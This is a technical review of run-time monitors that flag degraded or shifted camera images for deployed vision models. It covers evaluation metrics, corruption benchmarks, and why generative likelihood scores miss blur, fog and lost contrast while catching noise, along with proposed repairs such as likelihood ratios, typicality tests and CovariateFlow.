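# Monitors that flag degraded or shifted images for deployed vision models: generative likelihood, image-quality scores and detector-side degradation heads

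## What a monitor for a deployed vision model tries to detect

Vision models in cars, robots and aircraft are trained on one collection of images and then work on whatever their cameras capture. Fog, a smeared lens, low light or heavy compression can strip detail from those images and lower the model's accuracy without triggering an error message. Run-time monitoring adds a second component that checks each image during operation and warns the rest of the system when the model's output may be unreliable. Nobody labels images during operation, so the monitor has to work without the correct answers.

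When a car drives into thickening fog, its pedestrian detector can find fewer and fewer of the people at a crossing until it returns no detections at all. That is also the correct output for an empty road, so the braking software receives the same empty list in both situations. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) call this silent failure in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* and point out that an absence of detections is no evidence of reliable perception.

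### Degraded images and unfamiliar ones

A monitor, as used here, gives each input image a score at run time and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designers can set the threshold using only clean images. They run the monitor on a clean validation set, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of those images exceed. Becker and colleagues propose this procedure and note that it may need to be repeated when the camera changes.

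Fog is a case of covariate shift, in which the images look different but the meaning of their contents, and so their labels, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines it formally as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of a label given the input, p(y|x), does not change. The paper's examples include a model trained on daytime images and used at night, a faulty camera that produces blurred images, and more fog than the designers anticipated. The definition fits light fog better than dense fog, because a uniformly grey image does not show whether a pedestrian is present, and the label has to come from someone who knows what the street looked like without the fog. Degradation means any loss of image fidelity, such as blur, noise, compression, low resolution or weather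 effects.

Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of objects or scenes that are absent from the training data. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so any class the model assigns to the dog's pixels will be wrong. Terms vary in this literature. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and use "semantic shift" only for familiar classes in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck. Below, the term covers both.

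Unfamiliar content and degraded images need different alarms because they need different remedies. If a model has no class for dogs, denoising or retaking a sharp picture of a dog gains nothing, and the system has to act without a correct label. When a camera views an ordinary crossing through a wet lens, the model has all the classes it needs, and a wiper, a second exposure, a backup sensor or a switch to another model might restore its accuracy. A single alarm for both cases doesn't indicate which remedy to try. Becker and colleagues argue that general-purpose detectors of unusual inputs often respond to new content instead of poor fidelity, so they flag a clean image of a new place and miss a degraded image of a familiar one.

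### Why the detector's own confidence is not enough

An object detector returns a list of bounding boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Post-processing removes duplicates and keeps the highest-scoring boxes, typically up to 100 per image on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs. A deployed detector usually also discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold.

To grade such a list against human labels, evaluators match each predicted box to a real object if the two overlap enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the fraction of predicted boxes that match an object, and recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the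 curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the classes. The COCO version also averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

mAP has its critics. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, object that curves of quite different shapes can yield the same value, and that the measure rewards a detector for adding many low-confidence boxes. For monitoring, the limitation is more basic. mAP needs labels and a whole dataset, so nobody can compute it for the frame that the car's camera has just taken.

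The obvious substitute is the detector's own confidence score, but one problem is that networks can be wrong with high confidence. Many classifiers compute their scores with softmax, a function that, as Ferreira and colleagues explain, only rescales the outputs to look like probabilities. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right nine times in ten. More elaborate methods estimate uncertainty separately. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.

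The deeper problem is that these numbers describe individual boxes, while an alarm about the image requires one number for the whole image. Oksuz and colleagues get one by averaging the uncertainty of the three most confident detections, where uncertainty is one minus the confidence. If the top three boxes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the image gets an uncertainty of 0.2. If fog leaves only detections at 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, it gets 0.85, and an alarm would be appropriate. But a sharp photograph of an empty road may also yield only low-confidence detections. The way they choose their threshold shows this, because they blank out every labelled object in their validation images and treat the results as images that should have high uncertainty. This is reasonable if every proper input contains a known object, but it would produce false alarms on a quiet road at night.

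Their own conclusion is a good deal kinder to detectors. They found that a random image without any familiar object received a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one about 94 to 98 times in 100, depending on the detector and the dataset, and that uncertainty rose as they corrupted the images more strongly. They attribute this to training, in which a detector's classifier meets up to about a thousand times as many background regions as objects and so learns not to be confident everywhere. The evidence is strong for the question they asked. In that comparison, though, the unfamiliar images contained no known objects and the familiar ones did, so a lack of confident boxes was the right sign to look for. It is the wrong sign for telling an empty street from a hidden one. (On degraded COCO images, Becker and colleagues found confidence-based scores better than guessing at high severity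 but well behind their own monitor.)

Becker and colleagues write the trustworthiness of an output as a product, P(y|x, D) · P_deg(x). The first factor is the detector's prediction y for image x, given its training data D. The second depends only on the image and represents whether the image lies within an acceptable visual range. A degradation monitor tries to estimate the second factor, with or without bounding boxes.

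### Artificial corruptions

Researchers mostly test monitors on clean photographs that they have degraded by algorithm, because a photograph taken in real fog does not come with a clean copy of the same scene. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard method in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection for testing image classifiers.

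| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus; frosted panes; a fast-moving camera; a rapid approach |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice crystals on a lens or window; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour; stretched or contracted regions; an enlarged low-resolution image; lossy compression |

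Each corruption comes at five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which makes 75 variants in all. The same level may do very different amounts of damage from one corruption to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for such differences, they divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging over corruptions.

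In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions at five severity levels to the detection datasets PASCAL VOC, COCO and Cityscapes. Their summary score is a detector's average accuracy over all 75 variants divided by its accuracy on clean images. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector from 2015, average precision on COCO fell from 36.3 to 18.2, so it kept half. On Cityscapes, whose images contain many small objects, it fell from 36.4 to 12.2, keeping a third. The best model they tested on COCO kept 65%. In one example, the detector completely misses an object after they add snow, although a person can still see it clearly. Those detectors date from 2019 or earlier, but the newer YOLO and RT-DETR models that Becker and colleagues tested still lose accuracy steadily as severity rises.

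Both benchmarks were built to measure how well a model withstands corruption, and their makers ask researchers not to train on them. Research on monitors uses them differently, labelling every corrupted image as one the monitor should flag and every original as one it should not. This labelling is easy and repeatable, but it counts a miss when the monitor passes a faintly brightened image that the detector handles well. That is one reason some researchers prefer monitors that predict errors rather than shift.

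### Scoring the alarm

Three metrics recur in these evaluations, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a monitor scores 20 clean and 20 degraded images, with higher scores meaning more degraded.

| Score | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor scores a random degraded image above a random clean one. The 20 degraded and 20 clean images form 400 pairs. The twelve degraded images at 0.9 score above all 20 clean ones (240 pairs), the seven at 0.5 score above the 14 clean ones at 0.2 (98 pairs), and the last scores above none. The degraded image scores higher in 338 of the 400 pairs, so the AUROC is 84.5%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

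AUROC involves no threshold, but a working monitor needs one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the degraded images, here 19 of 20. The threshold must then be low enough to include the images at 0.5. Six of the 20 clean images score above that, so the false-alarm rate is 30%. The miss rate at 5% false alarms sets the threshold so that only one clean image in 20 may trigger the alarm. The threshold must then be above 0.6, and the monitor misses eight of the 20 degraded images, or 40%. Papers usually abbreviate these measures as FPR@95TPR and FNR@95TNR.

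So a monitor with an AUROC in the mid-eighties can miss two in five degraded images. None of the three figures depends on how rare degradation is. If one frame in 100 is degraded, this monitor, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise 60 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 frames.

### Three things to measure, and where they belong

Monitors for degraded images fall into three families, according to what their scores measure. A likelihood monitor fits a generative model to clean training data and scores a new image by its likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the image or its features, in the hope that a foggy street will score low. An image-quality monitor uses no-reference image-quality assessment (IQA), which predicts an image's quality from the image alone, usually to match human ratings. A degradation head is a small trained branch that takes the object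 detector's own features as input. It turns each image into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and measures its distance from the clean prototype, the average embedding of undegraded training images. An image can be improbable without being degraded, and a detector may still work well on images that people rate poorly.

Surveys of run-time monitoring usually group monitors by the part of the system they observe. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, distinguish monitors of a network's inputs, internal representations and outputs. Image-quality monitors fall in the first group, degradation heads in the second and confidence scores in the third. Likelihood monitors belong to the first group if they work on raw pixels and to the second if they work on the network's features. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude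 that no single monitor covers every risk.

They also think input monitors catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Ferreira and colleagues are more favourable about environmental conditions. In their review, even traditional signal processing on the input is good at detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather, but it falls short on new classes and semantic shift. Neither survey tested this, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that the published experiments conflict too much for firm conclusions. They add that an input monitor's independence from the monitored network makes it easier to build and maintain, but leaves it without information about which images that network handles badly.

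*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address. Operational-design-domain monitors check whether the system is working under the conditions its designers specified. Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, and out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs that the model itself is failing. The paper's test case, a detector that finds the runway during landing, shows why the other two are still needed alongside the first. The specification required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset did not record weather, so the domain monitor could only compare the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images, those readings stayed the same, so the domain monitor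 could not detect the change.

In this scheme, a monitor that uses only the input image is an out-of-distribution monitor. One that uses the model's internal features is an out-of-model-scope monitor, which evaluators should judge by whether the model's predictions were correct. The degradation head is hard to classify. It uses the detector's features, which implies that evaluators should test it against the detector's errors. But Becker and colleagues trained it to measure the state of the image and say its score is not a calibrated predictor of failure, which implies that it need only separate clean images from degraded ones.

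## Likelihood monitors and why degraded images can score as normal

Nobody can list in advance every way a camera might fail. Condensation, a scratched lens, a failing sensor and a changed compression setting all alter images differently, and a monitor trained on examples of some of these faults may miss the others. A likelihood monitor needs no examples of faults because it is trained only on clean images. It treats images with a low likelihood as suspect, since a network's prediction deserves little trust if its training data held few similar images. This idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, which *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) takes as its starting point.

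Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) argue for likelihood monitors in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* Training is unsupervised, so nobody has to collect or label faulty images, and the model makes no assumption about what a fault looks like. The monitor also needs no access to the detector it protects. They point out that if monitors depend on a particular model, each model has its own criteria for rejecting images, and these may vary widely even on the same dataset. A single likelihood monitor could serve a pedestrian detector and a lane-keeping network on the same camera, and stay in place when engineers replace either one.

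### How a model assigns a likelihood

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The likelihood of the image is the average of p(x|z) over every possible code, weighted by a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. There are far too many codes to compute that average exactly, so VAE users compute a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm:

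log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E_q is the average over the codes the encoder produces for the image, so the first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they match. Here it penalizes codes that depart from p(z). The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how well the encoder handles that particular image, so a low bound can mean either that the image is improbable or that the encoder represents it poorly.

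A normalizing flow removes this ambiguity. It is an invertible network f that maps an image x, written as a list of D pixel values, to a list z = f(x) of the same length. Training adjusts f so that clean images come out looking like draws from a simple density p_Z, again usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the model's likelihood exactly:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

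The Jacobian, ∂f/∂x, is a D × D table of how strongly each output number responds to a small change in each pixel. The absolute value of its determinant, |det(∂f/∂x)|, is the factor by which f stretches or squeezes a tiny volume around x. The formula includes this factor because f changes the volume of a region but not the probability it holds. For example, with a single pixel and f(x) = 2x, an interval 0.1 wide in x becomes 0.2 wide in z but holds the same probability, so the density over x must be twice the density over z.

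Researchers often convert the result to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by D. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

### House numbers that outscored the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They used it to score photographs of house numbers from SVHN, a dataset the model had never seen. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image contains 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers could not account for the gap.

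Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. A VAE and a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, gave the same ordering, as did a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 bits per dimension for clothing, 1.833 for digits). However, a model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

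Two side experiments suggest that degraded photographs can also score as normal, not just new content such as house numbers. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which roughly mimics a loss of contrast, raised the likelihood of both datasets. Images of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood measured, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. A noise-free frame from a covered lens would therefore pass this check with a better score than any proper photograph.

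### Simple images score high

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result to variance. Pixel values in house-number images have about the same average as those in CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so the images sit nearer the centre of the distribution, where the density is higher. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed more broadly, in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, that likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is.

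The likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 was used to separate CIFAR-10 from eleven other sets of images. The AUROC was 2.4% for uniform colours, 8.3% for house numbers, 60.9% for traffic signs and 100% for random noise. In another test, the likelihood of random-noise images rose steadily as the noise was averaged over larger and larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour.

One study measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood across all the datasets was below −0.9, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The study concluded that file size alone would detect unusual images about as well, or as badly, as the generative model does. A monitor based on likelihood is therefore more likely to flag noise than blur or lost contrast, because noise makes an image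 harder to compress, while blur and lost contrast remove detail and make it easier.

Newer models also tend to assign high likelihood to blurry or simple images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, assigned the highest likelihood to blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by likelihood under several kinds of model, and smooth, uncluttered pictures almost always came out on top.

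They also retrained Glow on only the 10% of training photographs with the lowest likelihood, which were also the most complex. The new model ranked the test photographs almost exactly as the old one had, with a rank correlation of 1.00. Even after training on a single complex photograph, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, kept the ranking after training on the 10% but lost it after training on one photograph. Adding more cluttered street scenes to the training data therefore probably won't remove the bias.

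Lu and colleagues also dispute the variance explanation. They added noise to the house numbers so faint that the pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet the likelihood of the house numbers fell below that of CIFAR-10. This refutes an explanation based on the total variance in each colour channel, which is what Nalisnick and colleagues compared. It doesn't show that variance is irrelevant, because the effect of variance depends on how it is arranged in the image. Faint noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, and a model that has learned that they rarely differ in smooth parts of a photograph will assign the noisy image a much lower density.

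### Guessing pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced how flows come to depend on neighbouring pixels. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer divides the pixels into two sets, leaves one set (x_a) as it is, and uses it to transform the other (x_b):

y = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

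A small network computes the shift t and the scale s from x_a alone. The layer adds the sum of its s values to the Jacobian term, so a large s raises the likelihood. But a large s also magnifies y, and large values are improbable under the Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only if x_b + t(x_a) is close to zero, which means −t must predict the pixels in x_b well.

In many flows the two sets alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every pixel to be predicted has visible neighbours on all sides. Copying the neighbours works well on nearly any smooth image. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small flow on images of clothing and found that it predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. The scale s was largest in patches of a single colour, which fits the finding that simple images score high. It also suggests that blur makes the prediction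 easier, by bringing each pixel closer in value to its neighbours, and that noise makes it harder.

The flows had the capacity to tell datasets apart, since they could be trained to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one. But this training requires examples of what the monitor should reject, and the main attraction of the approach was that it didn't need them.

Narrowing the small network so that it could not just copy its input corrected the likelihood ordering for clothing and digits. A flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces. Flows trained on an image classifier's features instead of raw pixels separated the datasets much better, with AUROCs near 100% in most pairings and 73% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. However, all of these tests used images with new content rather than degraded images, and a classifier's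 features may keep less information about blur or noise than the pixels do.

### A perfect model would have the same problem

If the architecture were the whole trouble, a better generative model would eventually fix it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that shows why it might not. Let P be the distribution of clean images, Q the distribution of some other images, and p_θ the model's density:

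E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

E_P and E_Q are averages over the two kinds of image. H is entropy, which is larger the more widely a distribution spreads. The monitor works only if the left side is positive, meaning that clean images score higher on average. Even for a perfect model, where KL(P ‖ p_θ) is zero, the left side is negative whenever the entropy of Q is lower than the entropy of P by more than KL(Q ‖ p_θ).

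An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a clean image consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1, and that the monitor uses exactly this density. No photograph looks like that, but the model is perfect by construction. The log-likelihood is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − 1,536 · log(2π)

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. For clean images this sum averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78, so the log-likelihood has a normal spread of about 39 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Now degrade the images:

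| Illustrative image | Average ‖x‖² | Average change in log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,072 | 0 |
| Noise of variance 0.1 added | 3,379 | −154 |
| Contrast cut to 0.8 | 1,966 | +553 |
| Uniform mid-grey | 0 | +1,536 |
| Contrast cut to 0.8, then noise of variance 0.36 added | 3,072 | 0 |

Cutting the contrast multiplies every pixel value by 0.8 and its square by 0.64, which raises the log-likelihood by 14 times its normal spread. A threshold with 5% false alarms is about 64 nats below the clean average and flags roughly 98% of the noisy images in the second row but almost none of the faded ones. The identity gives the same figure for the faded images, since adding the KL(Q ‖ p_θ) of 132.5 nats to the entropy difference of −685.5 gives −553.

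A monitor can address this by raising an alarm for scores that are too high as well as too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea, called typicality, into a test. A two-sided alarm would catch the faded and the uniform images, but not those in the last row of the table, where the two faults cancel. In this invented example, images with both faults have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, so no other monitor could catch them either. Real photographs, however, have structure that such a combination would disturb.

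The geometry behind the table is a standard fact about Gaussians in many dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use it in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* to introduce a more general objection. Nearly all clean images lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre, yet the density is highest at the centre, where there are practically no images. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a high density and still be too small to hold many images.

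Likelihood also depends on the units used for pixel values. If a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1 with density 2x, a brightness of 0.8 has four times the density of 0.2. Storing the same pixel as x⁴ loses no information but changes its density to 1/(2x²), so an original brightness of 0.2 then has sixteen times the density of 0.8. A monitor that flags low-density pixels would therefore switch from flagging dark pixels to flagging bright ones.

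Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-encoding images can change their densities almost without limit. Under mild conditions, whatever positive score is chosen for each image, some invertible re-encoding makes the image's density equal to it. A re-encoding can even swap the densities of a normal image and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These re-encodings are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input formats to defeat a monitor. But ordinary image processing, such as downsampling or high-dynamic-range conversion, also determines the representation, usually without regard to density. The proof shows that a density model, however good, need not give foggy images a low score, though it doesn't predict that they will score high.

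### Corrupted photographs

Viviers and colleagues tested the prediction directly. They trained Glow on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how well its likelihood separated them from CIFAR-10-C, a version with 19 artificial corruptions at five severity levels. Some of the AUROCs, in per cent:

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
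| Snow | 63 | 75 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| JPEG compression | 49 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 36 |
| Fog | 45 | 34 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Gaussian blur | 44 | 21 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Reduced contrast | 39 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 2 |

In the first row, the likelihood monitor separates even the mildest noise from clean images perfectly, although its training included no noisy images. In the bottom four rows, the score performs worse as the damage increases. At the strongest loss of contrast, a random degraded photograph scores as more abnormal than a random clean one in only about 2 of 100 comparisons. For the car driving into thickening fog, a monitor that behaved like this would become less likely to raise the alarm as the detector missed more pedestrians.

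Glow's average AUROC over all 19 corruptions was about 58%, which hides the difference between noise, which it detected, and blur, which tended to make images score as more normal than clean ones. On a corrupted set of ImageNet photographs the average fell to 36%, which Viviers and colleagues attribute to the smaller share of noise among its corruptions. A VAE's results on CIFAR-10-C also varied by corruption, with an AUROC of 98% on the strongest Gaussian noise, 4% on the strongest fog and 0% on the strongest loss of contrast, although it was scored by image similarity plus the KL term instead of the full evidence lower bound. Viviers and colleagues recommend plain likelihood only when designers expect nothing but noise. For other cases they propose another flow model, CovariateFlow, and another score, the normalized score distance.

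## Attempts to repair likelihood monitors

A monitor that flags low likelihoods catches noise but misses blur, fog and faded contrast. Most proposed repairs keep the generative model and change the score, either by subtracting a second quantity from the likelihood or by flagging values that are too high as well as too low. Others train the model on something other than raw pixels. Nearly all were first developed to detect new content, such as house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles, and a method that does this well may still fail to detect the degradation caused by a dirty lens.

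### Subtracting a second model's score

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that much of an image's likelihood comes from its background. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black. A model trained on images of clothing, which also have black backgrounds, predicts those pixels easily, so the digit gets a high likelihood whatever its shape. In their data, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood.

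To cancel this contribution, they train a second model on damaged copies of the training images, in which they replace pixel values at random (usually 10–20% of them). The damage breaks up the objects but leaves the model able to learn general background statistics. The monitor then compares the two models:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p is the likelihood under the ordinary model and p₀ the likelihood under the background model. Easy background pixels add about the same amount to both terms, so they largely cancel. A low ratio is suspicious because the ordinary model predicts the image little better than the background model does. With models trained on CIFAR-10, using the ratio instead of the likelihood alone raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 9.5% to 93.1%.

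Choosing the damage rate requires some examples of images the monitor should reject. Ren and colleagues used greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, though they report that simulated examples can also be used. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods trained on perturbed images fail on certain datasets.

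Ren and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution only if its class is absent from the training data, so a blurred photograph of a horse doesn't count if the training data included horses. Their likelihood ratio is meant to remove the effect of low-level statistics and keep the evidence about objects, but blur and lost contrast show up in those low-level statistics. They didn't test the ratio on corrupted photographs.

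Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary file compressor:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A compressor is in effect a general-purpose model of images, since a file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−n. A model trained on CIFAR-10 should need far fewer bits than the compressor for CIFAR-10 photographs, but its advantage should be smaller on other images, so a high S is suspicious. The earlier averages were 3.46 bits for a photograph and 2.39 for a house number. If the compressor needed 4.6 and 3.1 bits, the scores would be −1.14 and −0.71, and the house number would now be the more suspicious.

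With Glow, this correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0% and for images of one uniform colour from 2.4% to 100%. It helped much less when the unfamiliar images were ordinary photographs. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, the AUROC was 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with PixelCNN++. A mildly degraded photograph is much closer to the CIFAR-100 case than to the house-number case.

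The correction can also undo what plain likelihood did well. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports results for a VAE trained on pictures of clothing. Plain likelihood separated random noise from clothing perfectly, while the complexity-corrected score had an AUROC of 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. Noise is expensive for the model and for the compressor alike, so the subtraction can cancel it. (Serrà's own Glow and PixelCNN++ models, trained on CIFAR-10, kept their perfect score on noise.)

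Viviers and colleagues ran something close to a direct test on degraded photographs when they applied the VAE from the frequency-regularized paper, scored with the complexity correction, to CIFAR-10-C. The average AUROC was 57.2%, almost the same as Glow's with plain likelihood, but the corruptions detected well and poorly were roughly reversed. AUROC was 80.4% for reduced contrast, 69.1% for Gaussian blur and 10.9% for Gaussian noise. The last figure is so low because noise enlarged the compressed files by more than it raised the model's own term in the score. The VAE's unusual training, designed to make it concentrate on content, may also have contributed to these results.

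### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues needs no second model. It takes a batch of M images and raises an alarm if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. To set ε, they repeatedly draw M images from a clean validation set and record how far each batch's average strays from H. With M = 1 the test is simply a two-sided threshold on the likelihood.

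The test is far more sensitive with larger batches, because averages vary less than single values. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of batches. Batching could help a car's monitor, since the camera delivers ten frames in well under a second and fog would affect all of them. However, the threshold is set using independently drawn images, while ten consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Ten clean frames of a plain tunnel wall would all have a high likelihood, and their average would probably trigger a false alarm.

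Batching doesn't help if shifted images have the same average likelihood as normal ones. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at almost the same value as those for faces. The photographs' average was even closer to H than the average for new faces, so no threshold on the distance from H could have rejected the photographs and accepted the faces.

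*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that this kind of failure is always possible, because no method can guarantee results better than chance without an assumption about which unfamiliar distributions matter. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for a monitor with a single score. If different images can share a score, some other distribution of images always has exactly the same distribution of scores as clean images, so the monitor flags those images only as often as it flags clean ones.

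The proof moves probability between images that have the same score. Suppose half the training images show sunny streets and half show overcast ones, with the same distribution of scores for both. If the camera then delivers only overcast streets, the distribution of images changes but the distribution of scores does not. The theorem therefore weakens the claim that a likelihood monitor makes no assumptions about faults. Although it can be trained without such assumptions, any argument that it will catch a fault depends on them. The theorem doesn't show that a given monitor will miss fog or blur.

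Zhang and colleagues also dispute the reasoning behind typicality. They attribute the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images to errors in the trained model, while Nalisnick and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between where density is highest and where typical images lie. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, side with typicality and argue that a failed likelihood test need not mean a badly fitted model. The disagreement matters because better models would eventually fix estimation error but not a badly chosen test. The Gaussian example in the previous section shows that faded images can score high under a model with no estimation error. It is still unclear how much of the problem in real flows has that cause.

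### Fine detail, given coarse detail

Viviers and colleagues designed their repair for degraded images from the start. They assume that most sensor faults appear in an image's fine detail. They smooth each image x with a Gaussian filter about one pixel wide to get a coarse version, x_L. They then subtract this from the original to get the fine detail, x_H = x − x_L, which contains edges, texture and noise.

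They then define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of x_H given x_L while the distribution of x_L stays the same, and semantic shift as the reverse. This definition suits noise and slight blur but fits several of the standard corruptions less well. Halving the contrast halves both the coarse and fine parts. Adding the same brightness to every pixel changes only the coarse part, so a uniformly brighter photograph would be a semantic shift by this definition.

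Their model, CovariateFlow, is a flow that assigns a likelihood to the fine detail given the coarse version:

log p(x_H | x_L) = log p_Z(f(x_H; x_L)) + log |det(∂f/∂x_H)|

This is the change-of-variables formula again, except that the small networks inside the coupling layers also take x_L as input. The model can therefore learn how much grain is normal in a dark area, or how crisp an edge should be where the coarse version shows a strong change in brightness. It has about 0.95 million parameters, compared with 44 million for the Glow model in the same study.

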